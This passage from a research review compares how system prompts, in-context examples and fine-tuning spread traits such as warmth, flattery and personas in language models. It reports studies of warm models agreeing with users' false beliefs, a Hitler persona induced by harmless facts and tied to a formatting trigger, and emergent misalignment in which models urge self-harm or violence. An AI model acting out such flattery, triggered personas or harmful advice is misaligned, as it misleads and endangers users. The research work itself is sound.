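Hunter and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. It could read the definitions, questions, system prompts and judging instructions for all 24 traits, but not the results. In several conditions they gave it a theory of generalization, different each time, and in two others they let it use any method or its intuition. The correlation between its forecasts and the measured spillover ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. The forecasts made without a theory were among the best, and no theory clearly improved on them. Opus predicted the direction of change correctly in 64 percent of cases, slightly more often than the models did when they predicted their own changes.

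One theory was that spillover follows the correlations between personality traits in people. Its predictions scored 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the trait pairs most strongly correlated in people. It predicted the opposite of what cooperation training did, and it missed some large effects. For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2 units, but the theory predicted a change of about zero.

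All of these forecasts did worse than an inexpensive experiment with a system prompt, which suggests that measuring side effects is still more reliable than reasoning about them. Forecasters do much better on an easier task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unexpected way. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63 percent of trials and a leading language model did so in 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Opus had the harder task of ranking about 1,900 effects of all sizes, many of them close to zero.

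### How far the comparison goes

The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so any single effect may be partly due to chance. The average ratios and the correlations are more reliable because they combine hundreds of effects. The grading also seems fairly reliable. A second judge rescored 1,200 answers and ranked them almost the same way (0.92), but the researchers checked only a few scores against human opinion.

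The unequal doses are a bigger problem. Fine-tuning was very light for the Qwen models. One pass over 50 examples in batches of eight updates the weights about seven times. Heavier training would probably raise the taught trait more and might also produce side effects that a few updates don't. In reinforcement learning, the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so a model could partly learn to produce what that judge scores highly.

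System prompts also differ from fine-tuning in that they describe the trait instead of demonstrating it, so a difference in results could come from that or from the choice between prompting and training. Comparing demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning on demonstrations is fairer, but this is possible only for the two Qwen models, which are far smaller than the models most people use. The two had opposite results on how similar the side effects are.

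The study measures spread to other traits but not to distant subjects. Hunter and colleagues split one set of questions for each trait into a training part and a test part, so they never tested, for example, whether flattery taught on business plans also appears in code review. Light fine-tuning did not cause much more spillover into other traits than prompting once they allowed for the strength of the taught trait. These results count against the claim that training always causes more spillover, but they leave open whether training carries a narrowly taught trait to more distant subjects than prompting does.

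### Other studies that use both routes

Some side effects depend on what a model learned before it was taught the trait. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a thousand documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone brought out almost none of this behavior. When the researchers then taught the models only the duck style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

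Across three such characters, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on a thousand examples of one habit brought out the other in 49 to 93 percent of answers, and system prompts asking for the first habit did so in 45 to 56 percent. Without the documents, neither method brought out the second habit. Fine-tuning on similar but different habits brought it out in at most 10 percent of answers. A prompt for one trait can therefore unexpectedly bring out another if earlier training has linked the two, even if the link doesn't show in the model's ordinary behavior. Fine-tuning had the stronger effect in some cases, but a thousand examples give the model much more exposure to the habit than one instruction does.

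The links can also form chains. When the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers. No document mentioned the duck style and whisky together, so a developer could not have found the connection by searching for documents that mention both.

Prompting can also be the stronger way to teach a trait. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express emotions such as joy and anger. An instruction with examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3 percent of open-ended answers, compared with 73.5 percent for the best supervised fine-tuning. The side effects varied with the method, as in the study by Hunter and colleagues. Fine-tuning toward neuroticism made the model easier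 to trick into breaking its safety rules, while prompting for openness improved its handling of private information. Inducing joy weakened the model's safety, whether the researchers prompted for it or added it directly to the activations.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into three small models and measured the models' preferences among about 150 traits. Training changed many of these preferences, raising some traits and suppressing their opposites. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same persona. The researchers compared their method with system prompts on a different question, whether hostile prompts could break the persona, and found that the trained personas were harder to break.

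*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closest to comparing prompting and training when both teach the intended trait equally well. The study gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin. When asked about its name, birthplace and occupation, the model answered as the persona 100 percent of the time with a system prompt and 98.4 percent of the time after fine-tuning on 300 examples. A judge also rated how well the persona came through in answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The average score was 59.0 out of 100 with the prompt and 86.8 after fine-tuning. This is some evidence that training spreads a persona further than prompting does, even when both establish it almost perfectly. But the fine-tuned models also had the system prompt during the test, so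 the result shows what training adds to a prompt, and the 300 examples may have taught them to stay in character on this particular kind of question.

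## Warm and flattering tone from system prompts and from fine-tuning

Many companies want their chatbots to sound warm, but warmth can make a chatbot less accurate. Three researchers at the University of Oxford fine-tuned five models on friendlier versions of ordinary replies, and the models then gave more wrong answers and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Asking for the same warmth in a system prompt did less harm, but the researchers didn't report how warm the prompted models were. A later study also found that fine-tuning on ordinary replies can be just as harmful.

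### Training on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They sorted these into six types, including factual questions, coding and advice, and sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. Because the training data covered many subjects, the study measures whether training for warmth changes other traits, not whether warmth taught on one subject spreads to others.

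The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes over the data and then leveled off, so they tested the models at that point. The test questions were 500 trivia questions, 500 medical exam questions reworded as everyday queries, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions and 125 questions about disinformation such as conspiracy theories.

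Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and question sets, was 7.43 points. The University of Oxford's press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, gives an example. Asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version replied that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified documents supported the idea.

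The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Individual models vary widely around these averages. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives results for each model. On questions without personal remarks, warmth training lowered accuracy by 15.1 points in Mistral-Small but by only 0.25 in Llama-8B. When users expressed sadness, the gap widened in Qwen-32B and both Llama models and narrowed in the other two. The worst result was for Qwen-32B with a sad user who stated a false belief,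 where accuracy fell from 76.8 to 49.3 percent. The 10 to 30 point increase in warm models' errors given in the abstract and the press summary fits only some models and conditions.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

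### Cold replies and ordinary replies

To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', and were lower than the warm models' in every condition. If the choice of conversations or fine-tuning on rewritten text had caused the errors, the cold models should have made them too.

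The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o dropped a fact when it made a reply warmer, the cold reply probably lacked that fact too, so lost facts are an unlikely explanation. The control is weaker for GPT-4o than for the other two models because the researchers trained its cold version with a lower learning rate.

A cold style might also improve accuracy, as it seems to have done in Llama-70B. The control therefore shows that warm replies are worse training data than cold ones, but not that they are worse than ordinary ones. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared warm replies with ordinary ones in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. The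 table averages their results on misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

| Model | Change in accuracy with original replies (points) | Change in accuracy with warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which are long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions with short answers.

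The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations, a higher learning rate and mostly smaller models, all of which could make fine-tuning more damaging. Fine-tuning itself may not have harmed the larger models in the Oxford study, in which case warmth would explain their errors. Fine-tuning those models on the original replies would settle the question, but neither study did this.

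The criticism also has little bearing on false beliefs, because Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions of opinion. Their three models sided with the user 94 to 96 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 4,803 warm replies to questions much like those in the tests. Average accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medicine fell by less than 1 point, and they concluded that warmth was not the root cause of the errors. But this training also taught less warmth than training on the warm chats had. On a five-point scale of empathy in answers to counseling questions, Llama rose by 0.14 points rather than 0.81, DeepSeek rose by 0.09 rather than 0.94, and Qwen fell by 0.39. All three models' honesty scores also fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether pressure makes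 a model contradict the views it gives when asked neutrally. Warmth training can therefore make a model less honest even when it barely changes factual accuracy.

### The same warmth from a system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the original Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt that told them to act like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and use "we". GPT-4o had followed nearly the same instructions when rewriting the replies. The losses were smaller than after fine-tuning and less consistent across models and question sets. They reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when the user stated a false belief.

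Those are the largest losses, and typical ones were much smaller. The earlier version of the study reports accuracy over all four question sets for nine kinds of message, eight of which include personal remarks. The table averages the changes over all nine.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Llama-70B, no stated belief | Llama-70B, false belief | Qwen-32B, no stated belief | Qwen-32B, false belief |
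|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm fine-tuning | −5.7 | −7.0 | −10.8 | −17.2 |
| Warm system prompt | +2.3 | −0.3 | −3.2 | −9.5 |
| Cold fine-tuning | +5.6 | +6.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The warm prompt reduced accuracy much less than fine-tuning did, and slightly improved it in Llama-70B when the user stated no belief. But it made the models about as vulnerable to users' false beliefs as fine-tuning did. In Qwen-32B, the change in accuracy with the warm prompt was 6.3 points worse when the user stated a false belief than when the user stated none. After warm fine-tuning, it was 6.4 points worse. In Llama-70B, the figures were 2.7 and 1.3 points. These results come from only two models, but they suggest that the extra errors after fine-tuning are mostly not due to more sycophancy.

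Sad remarks had a larger effect after fine-tuning than with the warm prompt. When messages contained no false belief, a sad remark made the change in accuracy about 7 points worse in the fine-tuned Llama-70B and 11 points worse in the fine-tuned Qwen-32B, compared with messages without personal remarks. With the warm prompt instead of fine-tuning, the differences were only about 2 points and 1 point. A developer who tested the fine-tuned models only on neutral questions would therefore miss much of the harm. This weakness may not be general, because it didn't appear in the fine-tuned GPT-4o or Mistral-Small. Shi and colleagues also found little sign of it in the two models they trained on warm replies to test-like questions and then tested with emotional remarks.

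### Differences in dose

The prompt may have done less harm because it made the models less warm. Neither the main text of the published article nor the earlier version, including its appendix, gives a warmth score for the prompted models. The fine-tuned models learned from thousands of replies over two passes, while the prompted ones received a page of instructions, so the two methods may well have produced different amounts of warmth.

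Shi and colleagues gave the same system prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they had also fine-tuned on warm chats. The prompt raised its empathy score from 3.47 to 4.67, while fine-tuning raised it to only 4.28. The prompt also did more harm on two of the three question sets:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm system prompt | Warm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in empathy (five-point scale) | +1.19 | +0.81 |
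| Misconceptions (points) | −16 | −9 |
| Medicine (points) | −12 | −3 |
| Trivia (points) | +3 | −6 |

In this model, the method that produced more warmth also reduced accuracy more on average. We would expect this if dose explains much of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. But the result comes from a single small model, and the empathy test has only 100 different questions.

It is also hard to measure how warm a model is. The Oxford researchers used SocioT Warmth, which compares how likely GPT-2 considers a text to be after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues asked people which of two replies was more empathetic, this score matched their judgment in only 31 percent of cases, while GPT-4o matched it in 78 percent. Warmth and empathy aren't quite the same, and Ibrahim and colleagues had people confirm that the fine-tuned models sounded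 warmer than the originals. But a score that does worse than guessing on empathy is a poor tool for making a prompted model and a fine-tuned one equally warm.

Shi and colleagues tested whether stronger instructions do more harm by giving GPT-4o-mini four system prompts, ranging from a ban on emotional language to a demand for deep compassion in every reply. Empathy rose from 3.67 to 3.91, 4.18 and 4.73, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 91.5 percent to 89.6, 87.8 and 86.1. Wording also mattered, since the Oxford prompt lowered mathematics accuracy to 84.6 percent with an empathy score of only 4.34.

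The same Oxford prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 39 to 65 percent. Shi and colleagues suspect that its detailed instructions helped a weaker model organize its reasoning. A developer probably wouldn't expect a request for friendliness to improve mathematics, so prompts can have surprising side effects too.

### Agreeable characters

A developer can also make a chatbot friendlier by giving it a character in the system prompt. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model used a standard personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was, then played the character while responding to 4,950 opinion statements that invited agreement.

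In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with correlations of up to 0.87. But in the same nine models, the average character was less sycophantic than the model with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the user 36 percent of the time with no character and 5 percent as the average character. Adding a friendly character can therefore reduce sycophancy, which a study comparing only friendly and unfriendly characters would not show.

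Some of the drop may be due to the scoring. Shah and colleagues detected agreement by matching keywords and patterns, which may work less well when a model speaks in character. Automatic scoring can also exaggerate sycophancy in warm models. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of replies that ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy, wrongly flags as sycophantic. One reassures the user that they aren't malicious but says their promise of a job "created real harm". The Oxford study mostly avoids this problem because it checks whether answers are factually correct, so a kind tone alone can't make a correct answer count as an error.

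### GPT-4o and Grok

The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update came from training, and it reached users even though OpenAI had tested the update. According to OpenAI, the model also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user reported that it praised a deliberately absurd plan to sell "shit on a stick" as genius and recommended investing $30,000. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

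According to OpenAI's later, fuller account, quoted by Willison, each of the changes behind the update had looked beneficial alone. Results from automated tests and a small user trial also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. As a temporary fix, OpenAI used a system prompt with instructions to be warm yet honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Its quick effect suggests that a prompt can partly suppress a trait that training has strengthened.

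xAI's chatbot Grok had problems that the company traced to prompts. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. In a statement on July 12, xAI blamed an update that had added old instructions to the bot and had been active for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. One of the instructions told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led the bot to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were extremist.

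OpenAI said a similar instruction in ChatGPT's old system prompt had not caused the flattery. If both companies are right, much the same instruction did much more harm in one product than in the other. The difference could come from the other instructions, the posts Grok was reading or how each company had trained its model, so blaming a prompt doesn't rule out a role for training.

These cases show that both prompting and training can cause behavior that a company didn't intend and failed to stop before release. They can't establish which does so more often, because the public hears mainly about failures and the companies decide what to disclose. Neither company published a test that isolated the cause.

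Regular measurements from real conversations would be more useful, especially if companies published them before and after each change to a prompt or a model. Anthropic has published such figures for Claude, but not from before and after a change. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company reports sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance, but 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. When researchers trained sycophancy into small models, it varied much less by subject, so those experiments may not predict where it will appear in a deployed chatbot.

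## Personas picked up from examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can give a model a persona that nobody has named or described. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, a blog post from February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the prompt with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, and the models started calling themselves Hitler and giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other narrow examples had essentially no effect in the prompt, although fine-tuning on them does change a model.

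### Harmless facts about Hitler

Each fact is a question with a first-person answer. For example, the answer to "Where were you born?" is "I was born in Austria near the German border." Other facts are about daily habits or favorite music. None of the facts names Hitler or expresses a political view, and no single fact is enough to identify him.

The researchers placed up to 32 of these facts before a test question. They asked the model five questions about its identity (its name, birth year, town of birth and parents' names) and five about its values, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about men and women, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. They asked each question 20 times, always in a new conversation, which gave 100 answers of each kind for every number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored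 the answers about values from 0 to 100 for alignment, with low scores for harmful or hostile views.

Llama 3.3 70B changed abruptly. It identified as Hitler about half the time with six facts in the prompt and nearly always with fifteen. Its alignment score fell over much the same range, from about 92 with no facts to about 53 with around ten, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. A developer who tried two or three such facts would probably have seen an ordinary assistant, but with a few more the model would often have identified as Hitler.

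GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as fully, but the persona affected its other answers much less. It identified as Hitler in up to about 90 percent of answers, while its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same general pattern as Llama but needed more facts, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant. In some answers the models seemed to recognize that they were imitating someone.

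Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues had already found S-shaped curves like Llama's in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), and their Bayesian model also fits the Hitler results. They gave three small assistant models up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. In each example, the persona answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. But they tested the models on more questions of the same kind, so their curves show how many examples it takes to teach a persona, not how far it spreads.

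### Five questions or thirty-eight

The five questions about values make it easy for a Hitler persona to express terrible views. Berczi and colleagues also tested Llama on a wider set of 38 questions, which covered daily life, science and ethics, AI and society, and the kinds of questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74, a drop of 17 points, compared with 39 on the five questions. The score fell from about 91 to 68 on the questions used to detect emergent misalignment, but the persona had less effect on answers to many of the others, especially those on AI and society.

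The average therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers include. If the 38 questions include the original five, and both tests used the same number of facts, the average drop on the other 33 was about 14 points. The persona reached other subjects, but its typical effect was much smaller than the drop on the five questions.

An alignment score may also fail to reflect a persona. A model that answers a question about breakfast as Hitler may give harmless advice and score well. To measure how far the persona had spread, a judge would have to look for signs of it in every answer, including the harmless ones. This problem would arise less often with flattery, since a model can flatter the user in almost any conversation.

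### A trigger in the prompt

Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on formatting. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of answers from an ordinary assistant, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". They put a marker at the beginning and end of each Hitler fact and left the assistant's answers unmarked. The model identified as Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time when the test question had the same markers, and stayed closer to its default persona when it didn't.

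This result might only mean that models pay more attention to marked text, or that something in the Hitler facts made them easier to pick up, so the researchers moved the markers to the assistant's answers. The model then answered unmarked questions as Hitler and marked ones as the assistant, so it had learned from the prompt which persona went with the markers. The markers may still have had their own effect, because in both versions the model switched sooner for the marked examples.

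A persona can therefore spread across many subjects but appear only in one format. A developer who tested this prompt with unmarked questions would see little wrong. This could also happen by accident if the examples of a trait share a feature, such as a greeting or a layout, that the other examples lack.

### Counterexamples against a trained persona

Ordinary assistant answers in the prompt can also weaken a persona that comes from training, but they do much less after heavier training on the same facts. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and then put such answers in its prompt. After two passes over the data, the model identified as Hitler 71 percent of the time, and the answers restored 68 percent of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99 percent of the time, and the answers restored only 14 percent of the lost alignment.

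After one or two passes over the training data, the first four or eight counterexamples made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer format, which resembled the training data, triggered the persona before the content of the answers had much effect.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 that adopted a Hitler persona only when the markers were present. Marked counterexamples reduced its Hitler answers from 60 percent to zero. Unmarked ones seemed to raise them to 72 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the model treats marked and unmarked evidence separately. The fall to zero is convincing, but the 12-point rise could be due to chance if each figure comes from about 100 answers, as in the main experiment.

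### Famous and obscure people

Hitler is an unusually easy persona to recognize. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, and it worked less well on average:

| What the prompt contained | Answers that adopted the identity (%) | How far open answers reflected the persona (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 0 | 5.3 |
| 4 facts | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 facts | 15.2 | 7.2 |
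| 15 facts | 37.3 | 25.5 |
| 32 facts | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| System prompt describing the persona | 100 | 59.0 |

The average combines very different results for individual personas. The model adopted the identities of more famous people 80 to 100 percent of the time, but never those of more obscure people. Five of the 15 personas were invented types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s, with no well-known person for the model to recognize. If none of these five was ever adopted, the other ten averaged about 76 percent. Averaging also makes the change look gradual, even if each persona appears suddenly at a different number of facts.

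The last column suggests that the facts can be nearly as effective as a description once the model recognizes the person. Suppose the model scored 5.3, its score without any facts, whenever it failed to adopt the persona. With 32 facts, its answers would then have averaged about 55 when it did adopt the persona, close to the 59.0 for a system prompt. This estimate assumes that the model adopts a persona either completely or not at all, which may not be true.

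### Birds, dishes and cities

Examples in the prompt also made models adopt other characters from the earlier fine-tuning research. Berczi and colleagues used the Terminator, a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. A single example with the 1984 date made GPT-4.1 give evil answers about 44 percent of the time, and more examples raised the rate to between 70 and 79 percent. Llama reached only about 30 percent with 32 examples, although it had been more susceptible than GPT-4.1 to the Hitler persona. With the 1995 date, both models gave evil answers between 2 and 8 percent of the time. Facts about the US presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington produced presidential answers 40 to 60 percent of the time.

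Three datasets (old names for birds, Israeli dishes and German cities) produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the same datasets had changed models in earlier work. For example, a model trained on the bird names took on the character of someone living in the 1800s.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a persona only when the examples in the prompt point to a coherent character who appears often in the pre-training data. Facts about Hitler's birthplace, habits and tastes all fit one man, and the pre-training data contains a great deal about him. A list of birds doesn't point so clearly to anyone. The differences in results between famous and obscure people fit this explanation.

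It may also matter whether a simpler rule explains the examples. "Use the old name of the bird" predicts every answer in the bird dataset and has no implications for politics or technology. The Hitler answers cover his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits, which a model can predict together only by working out who the person is. They are also in the first person, so they directly contradict the assistant's usual description of itself, whereas using an old bird name is compatible with that description. Rewriting the Hitler facts in the third person, or the bird examples as a Victorian naturalist talking about himself, would help separate these explanations.

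Under the second explanation, flattery learned from the eight replies about business plans should often stay within business, because the rule "praise the plan" fits all eight. But a similarly narrow rule fits the bird names used in fine-tuning, and that effect still spread. A narrow rule may therefore explain why the effect didn't spread from the prompt, but it doesn't explain why it spread after fine-tuning. The amount of teaching might explain that, since fine-tuning can go over the same examples several times.

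These failures are some of the clearest evidence that training can spread a narrow pattern further than the same kind of examples in a prompt. They also suggest that training produces more surprising results. Someone who read fifteen of the Hitler facts could probably guess the persona, but would be less likely to guess that training on old bird names would change how a model talks about other things. But Berczi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make such predictions.

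### Reckless advice

Examples in a prompt can have broad effects even without a famous character. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then tested it on 64 questions, including 35 unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. On these 35, the model gave harmful answers 28.6 percent of the time after the financial examples and 31.4 percent after the sports examples. When the same advice appeared in the prompt as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1 and 1.4 percent.

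In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home after the examples, but suggested learning some basic phrases and getting to know people after the documents. The researchers drew ten separate sets of examples for each subject, and every set produced a gap, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of examples. With the financial examples, harmful answers were more frequent than after the documents on 21 of the 35 test questions.

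The effect depends heavily on whether the prompt presents the advice as behavior to continue. The researchers showed this by giving Gemini the same financial advice in several forms and testing it on all 64 questions:

| How the advice appeared | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Example exchanges, followed by a blank for the next reply | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0 |
| Exchanges labeled as bad examples | 0 |
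| Exchanges labeled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0 |

A request to continue safe documents produced no harmful answers, so the request alone wasn't the cause. Describing a harmful persona without any examples produced harmful answers more often than demonstrating one. In a related test, the rate for finance was 68.8 percent with a description and 41.4 percent with examples, and the rate for sports was 42.2 percent with a description and 23.4 percent with examples.

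The way a developer inserts the examples can also matter. When they appeared as text inside a single message, Gemini gave harmful answers to a new set of 35 questions 53 to 68 percent of the time. The rate was at most 4.8 percent when the same kind of advice appeared as the assistant's earlier turns, unless the final message asked the model to continue the pattern. If flattery works the same way, it might spread much further from eight flattering exchanges pasted in as a block of text than from the same exchanges entered as chat history.

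More examples didn't always have a larger effect. Gemini's rate was 40.6 percent with two financial examples and 39.7 percent with eight, but only 7.8 percent with 64, and the model refused more often as the prompt grew longer. Llama showed the opposite pattern with the Hitler facts, possibly because each additional fact is harmless, while many pieces of bad advice make the harmful pattern easier to notice. The Gemini result comes from a single set of examples.

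Most of the other models showed little or no effect. The financial examples produced harmful answers 10.9 percent of the time in Grok 4.1 and 1.6 percent in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but the researchers collected only 32 answers per condition from each, too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Older Qwen and Mistral assistants with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent effect, even in the tests that used 128 examples.

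A model that resists harmful examples in its prompt can still pick up harmful behavior from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B gave no harmful answers after eight financial examples in its prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and it gave harmful answers 12.6 percent of the time. The subject, the test questions and the amount of teaching all differed, so the two figures don't measure how much the methods differ in effect.

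There is less evidence on how far good traits spread from examples. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used three or eight examples in which a user suggests a wrong answer and the assistant gives the right one. The examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 13.4 points. But the test questions had the same form as the examples, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also become more honest when giving feedback on a poem or a business plan.

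### Base models

All these models had already been trained as assistants, so the examples had to compete with a default persona. A base model has no such persona, and a few examples can set its style on almost any subject. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a method called URIAL, which puts the same system prompt and three question-and-answer pairs before every question. The researchers had rewritten the answers to sound like assistants such as ChatGPT. On their own test, base models prompted this way followed instructions about as well as fine-tuned ones.

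*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the method on more base models and on MT-Bench, a standard instruction-following test. The method worked reasonably well but usually fell short of fine-tuning. Three examples drawn at random from a carefully prepared dataset worked as well as or better than the original three, so those particular examples weren't essential. The base models could probably already imitate a helpful assistant, as they could Hitler, and needed only a hint about what kind of text to continue.

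This would also help explain why Hunter and colleagues found it harder to teach traits by demonstration to an assistant than to its base model. But neither URIAL study tested for unwanted changes in other traits, so they found only the kind of breadth that developers want.

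## Fine-tuning on narrow data and its effects elsewhere

Putting old bird names in a prompt changed almost nothing, but fine-tuning a model on such names made it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Other datasets have much more limited effects. Models trained on one of them gave sexist answers about people but did about as well as before on general tests of alignment. Experiments that use fine-tuning alone show how much the effects vary between datasets and give some idea of why.

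### Harmful answers after narrow training

The best-known case of broad spread is emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues recount that researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, dangerous tips about extreme sports, and examples of cheating on harmless tasks.

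In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the usual test of eight open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, and a judge scored each answer for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that nonsense didn't count.

The rate of misaligned answers on this test depends heavily on the training data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. The average rate across the models was 18 percent after training on incorrect financial advice, 17 percent after sycophantic answers, 8 percent after invented facts, and zero after insecure code. Five of the 104 fine-tuned models had rates of 45 to 48 percent.

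The model matters just as much. Domingues and colleagues built a much larger test, on which the largest possible increase in bad behavior is 1. The average increase was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.2 in four Qwen and Gemma models. It was only 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. The increase was not clearly related to model size.

Both ends of this ranking are open to doubt. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use full attention, an unusual design, and LoRA left much of the other 48 untouched, which may be why the training affected the model less. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

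The sycophancy data are the most relevant to a developer who wants to teach flattery. Training on them raised the other bad behaviors by an average of 0.33, more than twice as much as training on incorrect financial advice did. Eight replies praising bakeries that are bound to fail are far less data, but this result suggests that a model trained to please people can also become worse in unrelated ways.

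### Uneven effects

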